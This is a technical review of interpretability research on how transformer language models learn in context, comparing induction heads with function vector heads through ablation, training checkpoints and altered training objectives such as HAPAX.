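A literal induction head has a problem when different tokens have followed the same token earlier in the text. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, matching on "San" doesn't determine which name should come next. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on this problem. They arranged a few random tokens in several fixed orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and joined these chunks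 at random. The token "c" leads to "a" in the second chunk and to "b" in the third, so predicting the next token requires identifying the current chunk. Harder sequences grouped the chunks into larger repeating units.

When the researchers zeroed all the induction heads, the 0.5B and 1.5B models fell to chance. The 3B model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had only small effects. The 3B model, the largest, may have stayed above chance because it had another way to solve part of the task, or because some useful heads scored too low on the induction test for the researchers to count them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

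Saanum and colleagues also found that induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right successor as the sequence went on, and that this depended on other heads that gathered information about the preceding tokens. When they removed one such head from the 1.5B model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, but could barely pick the right copy. Removing the whole group of context-gathering heads also sharply reduced the model's accuracy. Both groups are therefore necessary, and adding the drops in accuracy from removing each would count much of the same ability twice.

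Every sequence in the test consists of repeated tokens, which favours induction heads about as much as a test can. The test shows that induction in a modern model can be more sophisticated than the two-layer circuit. It provides little evidence about how a model handles a prompt such as "Peru: Lima; Japan: Tokyo; Kenya:", where it can't copy the answer from the prompt.

### How function vectors work

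Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry a description of the task itself. One such task is giving a word's opposite, as in the prompt "hot: cold; light: heavy; tall:". Their procedure tests one head at a time.

First they run the model on many prompts for the task, each with different words and ten correct examples, and record the head's output at the last token. Averaging these outputs removes most of what is specific to any one prompt and keeps what the prompts share, including the task.

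Next they shuffle the answers, as in "hot: heavy; light: cold; tall:". The examples no longer demonstrate opposites, so the model gives a lower probability to "short". Finally, they run the model on the shuffled prompt again but replace this one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; h := \bar{h}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

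where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $\bar{h}_t$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. If the probability of "short" is 0.10 with shuffled answers and 0.18 after the replacement, the head scores 0.08 on this prompt. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives its overall score.

The heads with the highest scores are the function vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly with ten good examples:

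| Model | Shuffled answers | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

In GPT-J, ten of the 448 heads were enough to produce these gains. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector for opposites, GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 67.7% of the time. It almost never did so without the vector.

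This is a sufficiency result, because the vector can start a task that the prompt doesn't demonstrate, but only removing these heads can test how much the model depends on them with a normal few-shot prompt. The method also shows why the reference set matters for mean ablation. Averaging the heads' outputs over prompts for one task preserves information about that task, which is why function vectors work, so a researcher who wants to erase that information has to average over different tasks or unrelated text.

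### Comparing induction heads with function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, measured on repeated sequences of 50 random tokens, and a function vector score, computed by the method of Todd and colleagues. They used the top 2% of heads on each score to represent that type, which is about 20 heads in Pythia-6.9b and one in Pythia-70m.

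In seven of the models, no head was in both sets, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The scores were still related. In most models, function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Except for some variations on familiar tasks, they had not used these tasks to compute function vector scores for this experiment. At first, they removed the heads that scored highest. Removing function vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads hurt more than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, the two effects converged.

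The convergence occurs because removing many induction heads also removes function vector heads, even in a model where the top 2% sets don't overlap. For example, a function vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction is outside the top 2% of induction heads, but removing the top 10% removes it.

To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation "with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next one instead. When removing function vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for induction. With these exclusions, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In Pythia-70m, the smallest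 model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

They repeated the experiment, this time measuring the token-loss difference on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. In the smallest models, neither kind of head mattered clearly more than random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads, the reverse of the few-shot result, but the gap narrowed as models grew.

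The three 3-billion-parameter models in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* show the same pattern. Function vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance, but removing induction heads damaged the token-loss difference more.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason for the conflict with earlier work. The 3-billion-parameter models help to explain how it produces opposite rankings. While the harm from losing induction heads grew with position, the harm from losing function vector heads stayed roughly level after the first few tokens. The token-loss difference hardly registers harm that is equal at the 50th and 500th tokens. These invented figures, in nats, have the same shape:

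| Heads removed | Added loss at the 50th token | Added loss at the 500th token | Fall in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector heads | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Function vector heads matter more here at both positions, yet removing the induction heads reduces the token-loss difference ten times as much as removing the function vector heads. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The token-loss difference leaves out early gains, so it barely registers the contribution of a head that recognises the kind of text within the first 50 tokens and keeps using that information.

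Few-shot accuracy is also a biased measure, because Yin and Steinhardt select function vector heads for their ability to restore correct answers in few-shot prompts, but select induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. Selecting function vector heads should therefore predict few-shot accuracy better. The evaluation uses mostly new tasks, which guards against heads that matter only for the selection tasks, but both sets of tasks have the same format. For models above 1 billion parameters, the result is good evidence that induction scores are a poor guide to which heads matter for few-shot learning, but weaker evidence that matching and copying play little part in few-shot learning.

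The few-shot results undermine the common interpretation of the 2022 hypothesis, that induction heads explain how a model learns a task from examples. They don't directly refute the hypothesis itself, which was about the token-loss difference.

### What overlap can explain

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies, including those of Bansal and colleagues and of Crosbie and Shutova, may have credited induction heads with effects that came from function vectors. Suppose that removing 50 induction heads lowers accuracy by 12 points, and that sparing the five that are also function vector heads reduces the drop to 2 points. The other 45 heads then contribute little to accuracy. The remaining 10 points depend on the five heads that serve both functions, and sparing them can't show which function mattered.

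Yin and Steinhardt's best answer is the opposite test. They removed function vector heads while keeping the leading induction heads, and few-shot learning still got much worse. This is persuasive evidence that few-shot learning needs more than the strongest induction heads. The test doesn't isolate function vectors completely, because many of the heads they removed were probably still well above average at induction.

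Overlap between induction heads and function vector heads seems less able to explain the drops Crosbie and Shutova found after removing only 1% of heads. If Llama-3-8B resembles the models Yin and Steinhardt tested, its ten best induction heads should include at most one or two leading function vector heads, though one or two could matter a lot. The blocking experiment doesn't settle this either, because on the letter tasks it stopped heads from attending to labels in the usual way, and Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

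The tasks may explain more of the difference in results. Every correct label in the pattern tasks, "Foo" or "Bar", already appears in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example can copy its label. Yin and Steinhardt took many of their tasks from Todd and colleagues, whose collection includes many abstractive tasks, where the answer is not in the prompt and the model has to produce it from what it learned in training. Induction heads should matter less for these tasks. The models differ too, so a fair comparison would run both sets of tasks on the same models, with exclusion.

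### Compensation and cancellation

A small drop after ablation can come from redundancy, as in the earlier example of circuits X and Y, or from compensation, in which later heads change their behaviour when an earlier one is removed. If a head adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer and later heads add an extra 0.7 when it is missing, the score drops by only 0.3. Ablation therefore measures how much worse the model does without the head, which can differ from what the head contributes in the intact model.

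Removing many heads at once reduces this problem when the backups belong to the group under test, but not when they belong to another group. In the experiment with exclusion, the strongest function vector heads always remain, and they may be able to take over from missing induction heads. If so, induction heads could contribute to few-shot answers in the intact model and still look no more important than random heads. Removing each group alone and then both together, as with circuits X and Y, would test this.

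Heads can also have opposing effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, short lists of labeled number pairs and had them label a new pair. In one task, the label is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7 and B otherwise. Among heads sensitive to the labels in the lists, Wang found "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it.

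Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, zeroing the writers lowered the correct label's advantage over the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both left it almost unchanged, so testing only the whole group would have missed both effects. The models were not good at these tasks, so cancellation may be less important where a model performs well. In the combination above, the intact model got 54.6% right, where guessing gives about half.

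*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly found that removing three induction heads improved performance on repetition, recursion and centre-embedding tasks. The average effect of removing a group of induction heads could therefore be near zero even if some of them help performance and others hurt it.

Wang's results also depended on the type of ablation. Zeroing the writers lowered accuracy in every case, but replacing their outputs with averages lowered it on one family of rules and raised it on the other. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with mean ablation, zero ablation and outputs taken from other heads, which makes their main finding more trustworthy than a result from a single method.

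### MLPs and the limits of ablation

Comparing two kinds of attention head leaves out most of a model's parameters. In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues could remove about 70% of the attention heads before average accuracy fell much, but only about 20% of the MLPs, or 10% when the prompt contained examples. On some tasks, removing a single MLP raised or lowered accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. An MLP in this model is far larger than a head, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the model was clearly less able to do without its MLPs.

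Function vectors suggest what some MLPs may be doing. Todd and colleagues found that adding a function vector works well in the early and middle layers but much less well in late ones. They infer that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers rather than carrying out the task itself. For "Peru: Lima; Japan: Tokyo; Kenya:", function vector heads may signal that the task is to name a capital, while later layers supply "Nairobi". Removing either step would ruin the answer, so the drop in accuracy wouldn't show which step is the main mechanism.

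Other heads may also have a role. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high and found heads that jointly pass on the instruction to add one. The circuit resembles induction, but these heads did not overlap with the function vector heads. Comparing only induction heads and function vector heads would miss them or misclassify them.

Ablation has not yet shown what share of the total token-loss difference induction heads account for, which is the most important number for the 2022 hypothesis. Induction heads had a larger effect on this measure than function vector heads in models from 345 million to 7 billion parameters, but that doesn't show that they account for most of it. Because the gap narrows as models grow, it is risky to extend even this ranking to models ten or a hundred times larger. Ablating a finished model also can't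 show whether the model needed induction heads earlier in training to develop the function vector heads it came to rely on.

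## How the mechanism changes during training

The circuit that first produces in-context learning may not be the one that sustains it later in training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this when they interpreted the smeared-key experiment, and thought the case for induction heads was stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. Other researchers have since compared checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, to find out when circuits form and whether they last.

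### What a constant score can hide

After the phase change, the token-loss difference stays at about 0.4 nats, but the loss at the 50th token keeps falling. The same reduction is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, because copying helps less with tokens the model has already learned to predict. A model that hasn't yet learned that "Francisco" often follows "San" benefits greatly from copying an earlier "San Francisco". Once it knows the phrase, it predicts "Francisco" well the first time and gains little from copying the second time. If half of all tokens belonged to such common phrases, copying might lower the loss early in training by 0.6 nats on these tokens and 0.2 on the others, an average of 0.4. Later it might lower the loss by only 0.2 on both, an average of 0.2. If the token-loss difference were still 0.4, something else would have to supply the missing 0.2 nats.

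That could be a new circuit, or the same induction heads matching longer phrases or text with a loosely similar meaning. A constant score is compatible with both, and we have ablation evidence that induction heads remained the main mechanism only for the small attention-only models.

Subject-verb agreement is a real example of behaviour that stays stable while the parts producing it change. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how Pythia models learn that "The key to the cabinet" continues with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The 1-billion-parameter model got 99.0% of such pairs right at step 2,000 of 143,000 and 94.8% at the end. Early on, two attention heads controlled the choice of verb, but later a third head did. The number of MLP neurons needed for at least half of the effect also changed, from about 42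 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000.

Different heads can carry out the same algorithm, though. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads compensated. On sentences like the one about Mary and John in the store, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name. The importance of each step stayed fairly stable in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even as individual heads changed roles. A change of heads is therefore weak evidence for a change of mechanism unless the new heads also do something new. Tigges and colleagues warn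 that the results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more algorithms.

### From induction heads to function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt found such a change of function. They measured induction and function vector scores at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Since Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, the step numbers convert easily to tokens:

| | Induction heads | Function vector heads |
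|---|---|---|
| Appear near step | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Tokens seen by then | 2 billion | 34 billion |
| Share of training completed | 0.7% | 11% |
| Scores afterwards | Sharp rise, then level or slightly lower | Gradual rise until the end |

Many heads that ended as strong function vector heads had started as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were about as high as those of specialised induction heads, but then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction.

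Eight checkpoints are too few to date either event precisely, but the onsets are far enough apart that their order is clear. The order partly explains why induction heads became function vector heads and not the reverse, because there were no function vector heads early in training. Once they appeared, though, they could have become induction heads during the remaining 89% of training, so it is informative that none did.

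The delay is harder to interpret because a head gets a high function vector score only if its output raises the probability of the right answer, which depends on the rest of the model. If a head already signals "name the capital" at step 1,000 but later layers haven't yet learned that Kenya's capital is Nairobi, the head would score close to zero. Some of the gap between step 1,000 and step 16,000 could therefore reflect slow learning elsewhere in the model. The decline in induction scores doesn't have this problem, because those scores depend only on where a head attends.

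Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector scores rose, and kept rising throughout training. Induction heads may therefore have caused the first gains in few-shot learning, even if other heads matter more in the finished model. Another circuit that formed in the same period could also have caused them.

An induction head is plausibly a good starting point for a function vector head because it already attends to useful tokens. In "hot: cold; light: heavy; tall:", a head that matches the final colon with earlier colons attends to "cold" and "heavy", the tokens that followed them. Function vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so training could turn an induction head into one largely by changing what information it carries over from those tokens. The training histories are consistent with this account but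 don't test it.

### Precursors or heads with two jobs

One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads may be an early version of function vector heads. On this view, the simpler mechanism helps the model develop a better one, which then replaces it. The one-way change from induction heads to function vector heads supports this, as does the position of function vector heads in slightly deeper layers, where one might expect more abstract computation. The conjecture also fits the finding that removing induction heads with low function vector scores did little harm to few-shot accuracy in larger models. However, it does not explain how every function vector head forms, because some had low induction scores throughout training.

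Alternatively, a function vector head may combine induction with another mechanism. Its induction score would then fall because its attention now serves several purposes, even though it still does induction where induction applies. This would explain why induction and function vector scores are correlated across heads. Yin and Steinhardt object that if the combination were important, function vector heads outside the top 2% for induction should matter less, but removing them still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy.

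This objection is weaker than it may seem, because a head outside the top 2% can still be good at induction. The precursor account seems better supported for the heads whose induction scores fell, but the evidence doesn't exclude the other account, and each could be right about different heads. Even a clear case of a head changing function would show only that training reused that head. It wouldn't show whether the model could have developed function vectors without any induction heads.

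### Circuits that form in stages

Researchers can follow such changes more closely in small models trained on artificial tasks. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) designed a problem that a model can't solve by copying. Each prompt contains four labeled items, followed by a new item for the model to label. There are three possible tasks, each of which assigns labels to the items differently. The new item isn't among the examples, so the model has to work out which task the examples come from and recall the new item's label under that task.

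A model with two attention layers and one head per layer learned this in three stages:

| Stage | Accuracy | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The new item alone |
| 2 | About 75% | The new item and the labels in the prompt |
| 3 | 100% | The new item and the pairing of items with labels |

In stage 1, the model has learned the item's possible labels but does not identify which task applies, so its accuracy can be little better than one in three. In stage 2, the first layer attends to the labels without linking them to their items. In stage 3, the first layer combines each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer collects these pairs to identify the task.

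The stage 2 circuit is surprisingly useful. Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler version with two tasks and $K$ items, in which each item has a different label within a task and no item has the same label in both tasks. Suppose the new item has label 5 in one task and label 9 in the other. If 9 already appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be 5. Only one of the other $K-1$ items has label 9 under the correct task, and it is among the four examples with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise the model has to guess between two labels. Its expected accuracy is therefore

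$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

This gives a predicted accuracy of 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. When the researchers restricted models to the stage 2 attention pattern during training, the models' accuracy matched these predictions almost exactly. This is better evidence that the circuit explains the accuracy than the fact that the two changes happened at the same time. The circuit may also explain why language models often do well even when the labels in their examples are random, since it never uses the pairing of items with labels.

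The stages depend on the data. When there was one task and the model could copy the answers, the usual induction circuit formed in a single stage. With two or more tasks, the model went through several stages, but it tended to skip stage 1 when there were 32 items and stage 2 when there were 128 or more. Training on one kind of text may therefore produce an intermediate circuit that training on another kind does not.

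With two heads per layer, accuracy rose much more smoothly. One head came to rely on the new item alone, while the other ended with a pattern like stage 3's. Around step 30,000, the second head's attention briefly resembled stage 2, but accuracy did not jump. A large model has hundreds of heads, so a smooth accuracy curve is poor evidence that no circuit changed abruptly.

Minegishi and colleagues also studied attention in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on sentiment prompts with two examples. Attention from labels to their reviews was stronger in early layers, and attention from the final position to the labels was stronger in later ones. This resembles the order of the two layers in stage 3. But these measurements are averages over all the heads in each layer of a fully trained model, so they don't establish that GPT2-XL uses the same circuit or went through the same stages.

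### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose in-context learning while its training loss keeps improving. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled characters followed by one that the model had to label, and three of the eight were from the same class as the final character. The model could copy the label from the context or, because each class kept the same label throughout training, memorise it.

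To test whether a model was using the context, the researchers gave it sequences with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Accuracy on these rose and later fell, while accuracy on sequences without a matching example slowly increased. An earlier study of the same set-up had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the decline did not appear in its results. Deeper models did not consistently keep in-context learning longer. More classes and a moderately skewed class distribution, both features of natural language, delayed the decline. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent it, at least for the length of these runs.

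In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer attention-only model and examined its circuits. The model's final strategy was a hybrid. It memorised which label belonged to each character but could use that knowledge only when the label appeared somewhere in the context, even if it was next to the wrong character.

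The second-layer heads that had done induction were still there. The researchers combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier checkpoints, and the resulting models behaved almost exactly as the original model had at those checkpoints, except at the very start. So the second layer had barely changed. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, which gave the second layer different information. A head can therefore stop doing induction without any important change in its own weights. Changes in earlier layers could likewise have caused the falling induction scores in the Pythia models.

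Further experiments showed that the two strategies helped each other as well as competing. A model trained only on data that required in-context learning learned slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of the model that had ended with the hybrid strategy and kept that layer fixed. That model had once used induction, so they repeated the test with second layers from a model trained only on data that required the hybrid strategy. Layers saved after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones did not.

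This is a warning about reading a training history as a chain of causes. In-context learning came first, yet the slow development of the hybrid strategy helped it to appear. Singh and colleagues represent the relationship with a small mathematical model that learns four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

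The stars mark target values. Because $\otimes$ multiplies every combination of entries, a strategy works only when all three of its parts match their targets. In-context learning needs $a$, the hybrid strategy needs $d$, and both need $b$ and $c$, which stand for the shared second layer. The constant $\mu$ keeps the first bracket above zero, so only the hybrid strategy can reduce the product to zero. The last term penalises learning both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ had 160 entries and $a$ only 20, so the model learned $a$ first, then lost it as it learned $d$.

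If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy wins permanently. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it could solve the task as well as the other strategy. In the original data, the final character and its match were different drawings of the same character, which made matching imprecise. With identical drawings, in-context learning persisted in the small model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model.

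Neither study trained a language model on text, and few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models rose throughout training, so the fading may be rare in practice. The experiments are more useful as proof that a model can replace one strategy with another while its training loss falls smoothly, and that the two strategies can share parts.

### What the training data decide

Even a model with a suitable architecture, which the smeared-key experiment was designed to provide, won't form induction heads if they don't help it predict its training data. Aoyama and colleagues, whose formula predicts when the heads emerge, trained models on web text and reduced the share of sequences with repeated word pairs. This made prefix-matching scores rise less steeply but did not significantly change when they started to rise. With sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed.

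They then trained 60 two-layer models on generated text with controlled repetition. Its frequency, $P_A$, is the share of positions where a token that already has a successor in the sequence occurs again. Its reliability, $P_B$, is the probability that the same successor follows. The fitted boundary between models with and without induction heads was

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

If tokens repeat earlier ones at 1% of positions, the token that came next the first time has to follow again about 89% of the time for induction heads to form. If they repeat at 90% of positions, about 16% is enough. This reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 10% and the reliability 30%, but not when the values were swapped, although repeated pairs make up 3% of positions in both cases.

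In fully synthetic data where each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, repetition alone produced no induction heads by the prefix-matching measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Near the boundary, a skewed word distribution and groups of similar words also helped induction heads form.

The amount of training data also matters, and the type of attention affects how suddenly the circuit appears. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer network that learns to output the previous token, the job of the first head in an induction circuit. With softmax attention, the theory has two competing solutions, one that attends to all positions almost equally and one that attends mainly to the previous token. The preferred solution switches abruptly to the previous-token one at a training set size of about 300. With linear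 attention, the previous-token pattern develops gradually. Training with an ordinary optimiser confirmed this difference, but only on this simplified task.

These results help predict when induction heads will form, but not how long they will remain important. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether forming induction heads earlier changes a model's eventual in-context learning. In their experiments, the final loss on new text was lowest when the heads formed at an intermediate time, but they shifted the timing by changing the batch or context size, either of which could affect the loss directly. The smeared-key experiment also does not show whether an earlier start changes the final mechanism.

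### Order and dependence

Checkpoints can show that induction heads appear before function vector heads and that some heads change from one kind to the other, but not that function vector heads need induction heads to form. We would see the same changes if both kinds needed a common component, such as a previous-token head, and induction was quicker to learn. We would also see them if function vectors could develop in any head, and training happened to reuse heads that already attended to the answers.

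Changing what a model can learn can separate these possibilities, whereas more frequent checkpoints would not. In a minimal model with 19 adjustable quantities, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) restricted training to the three that together make up an induction head. The head still formed, slightly faster than when all 19 were trained, so it didn't depend on the other 16. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) instead transplanted an induction circuit into an untrained model.

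Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects function vector heads. If induction heads must form first, function vector heads should appear late or not at all. If the two kinds only share an earlier component, removing the induction heads while leaving that component in place should make little difference. If the two mechanisms compete for the same heads, function vector heads might appear sooner.

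## Changing the training signal or the starting weights

One way to test whether function vector heads need induction heads is to train models whose induction heads are weaker or stronger than usual, or present from the start, and see what else changes. Researchers have done this by changing the training text, the starting weights or which predictions count toward the training loss, while keeping the transformer's design the same. Like the smeared-key experiment, these studies intervene on how the induction circuit forms.

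### Removing the reward for copying

To weaken induction, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, introduced a training method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. An ordinary language model learns from its loss on every token. HAPAX leaves out the loss on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. It skips position $j$ if the pair of tokens ending there has already occurred in the same context:

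$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j$$

In "the old mill burned and the old mill fell", this rule skips the second "old" and the second "mill". It keeps the second "the", because "and the" is a new pair, and it keeps "fell", because "burned" followed "mill" the first time. The model still reads the skipped tokens and can use them to predict later ones.

The rule removes the reward for copying and also discourages a HAPAX model from copying. At every token that still counts towards the loss, an induction head either has nothing to copy or promotes the wrong token. At "fell", for example, it would promote "burned", and the loss penalises this mistake. This pressure against copying affects how to interpret several of the results.

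Şahin's team trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens, using the published settings of the Pythia models. The HAPAX rule removed 31.7% of the tokens (13.2 billion) from the loss. A stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX, also skipped pairs that resembled an earlier pair, so "National" with a space in front counted as a repeat of "National" without one. It removed 52.5% of tokens, probably including many that had little to do with copying.

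Both versions greatly reduced copying. In one test, the models read 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. At the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower with HAPAX than in the ordinary model, and 89% lower with the stricter version. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them abruptly. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token that copying would predict, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. One would expect this if training penalised copying.

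To test whether learning from a third fewer tokens was enough to slow induction, Şahin and colleagues trained another model for 5,000 steps, skipping the same number of tokens in each context but choosing them at random. It scored 93.5% on the repetition test, close to the ordinary model's 93.7% at that point, while the HAPAX model scored 13.3%. The HAPAX model's low score was therefore due to which tokens it skipped, not how many.

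### Few-shot learning with weak induction heads

The researchers then tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples and a model can get it right by copying. They therefore ran each task in a standard form and in a form where no example had the same answer as the question. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

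| Type of task | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

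In the standard form, HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. With the answer excluded, it did better on 26 of 28. On these prompts the two models also began to improve at similar points in training, so weak induction did not noticeably delay the ability.

The figure of 26 out of 28 probably overstates how well HAPAX does, though. When no example shares the correct answer, every answer in the examples is wrong for the query, which favours a model that has learned to avoid repetition. The sentiment task is an extreme case. If the labels are "positive" and "negative", a positive review can appear only after five negative ones, so a model that tends to output a label missing from the examples has an advantage even if it ignores the review. Excluding the correct answer from the examples cut the ordinary model's accuracy on this task from 64.6%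 to 2.7% but raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%.

The linguistic and translation tasks are more convincing, because excluding the answer made almost no difference to either model. HAPAX gave the correct plural of a noun 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary model. It also did better at naming capitals in the standard form, with 42.3% against 29.6%. These results show that a model with little ability to copy can learn to do the tasks, but not that HAPAX understands them better, since the ordinary model may have lost some points by copying an answer from the wrong example. HAPAX also uses the examples, since its accuracy on most tasks was higher with five than with one.

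The stricter version reduced accuracy more. It averaged 10.9% in the standard form, about half the ordinary model's accuracy, and 12.8% with the answer excluded, compared with the ordinary model's 15.1%. With the answer excluded, it still did better on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed significant differences. Because the stricter version removed more than half of the training signal, its lower averages aren't good evidence that the remaining induction had been important.

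Function vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model and remained important for abstractive tasks. This is strong evidence against the version of the precursor conjecture in which a model must first develop many strong induction heads. A weaker version, in which a little induction is enough for function vector heads to start forming, is still possible because the HAPAX model had one strong prefix-matching head and kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on the repetition test.

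HAPAX also doesn't directly discourage previous-token heads, which are useful for other purposes, such as combining the pieces of a split word. Şahin and colleagues found that these heads can produce some prefix matching without further training. They took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. If function vector heads and induction heads both depend on access to the preceding token, HAPAX could weaken induction while leaving the previous-token heads largely intact.

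The main results come from one training run per condition. Two more sets of runs with different random seeds, number formats and hardware gave similar results, as did a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters. The absolute scores are low, particularly for translation, so other kinds of abstractive learning that need larger models could still develop differently.

### Copying and the token-loss difference

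HAPAX had a very different effect on the token-loss difference, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. The ordinary model's score rose suddenly, as usual, but the scores of both HAPAX versions got worse during training. The researchers then recalculated the measure using only texts in which exact copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these texts, the ordinary model's score no longer rose suddenly and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's.

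This supports one part of the 2022 hypothesis, since the abrupt improvement seems to consist mainly of better predictions of repeated text. But it means the phase change is a poor sign of when few-shot learning in general begins.

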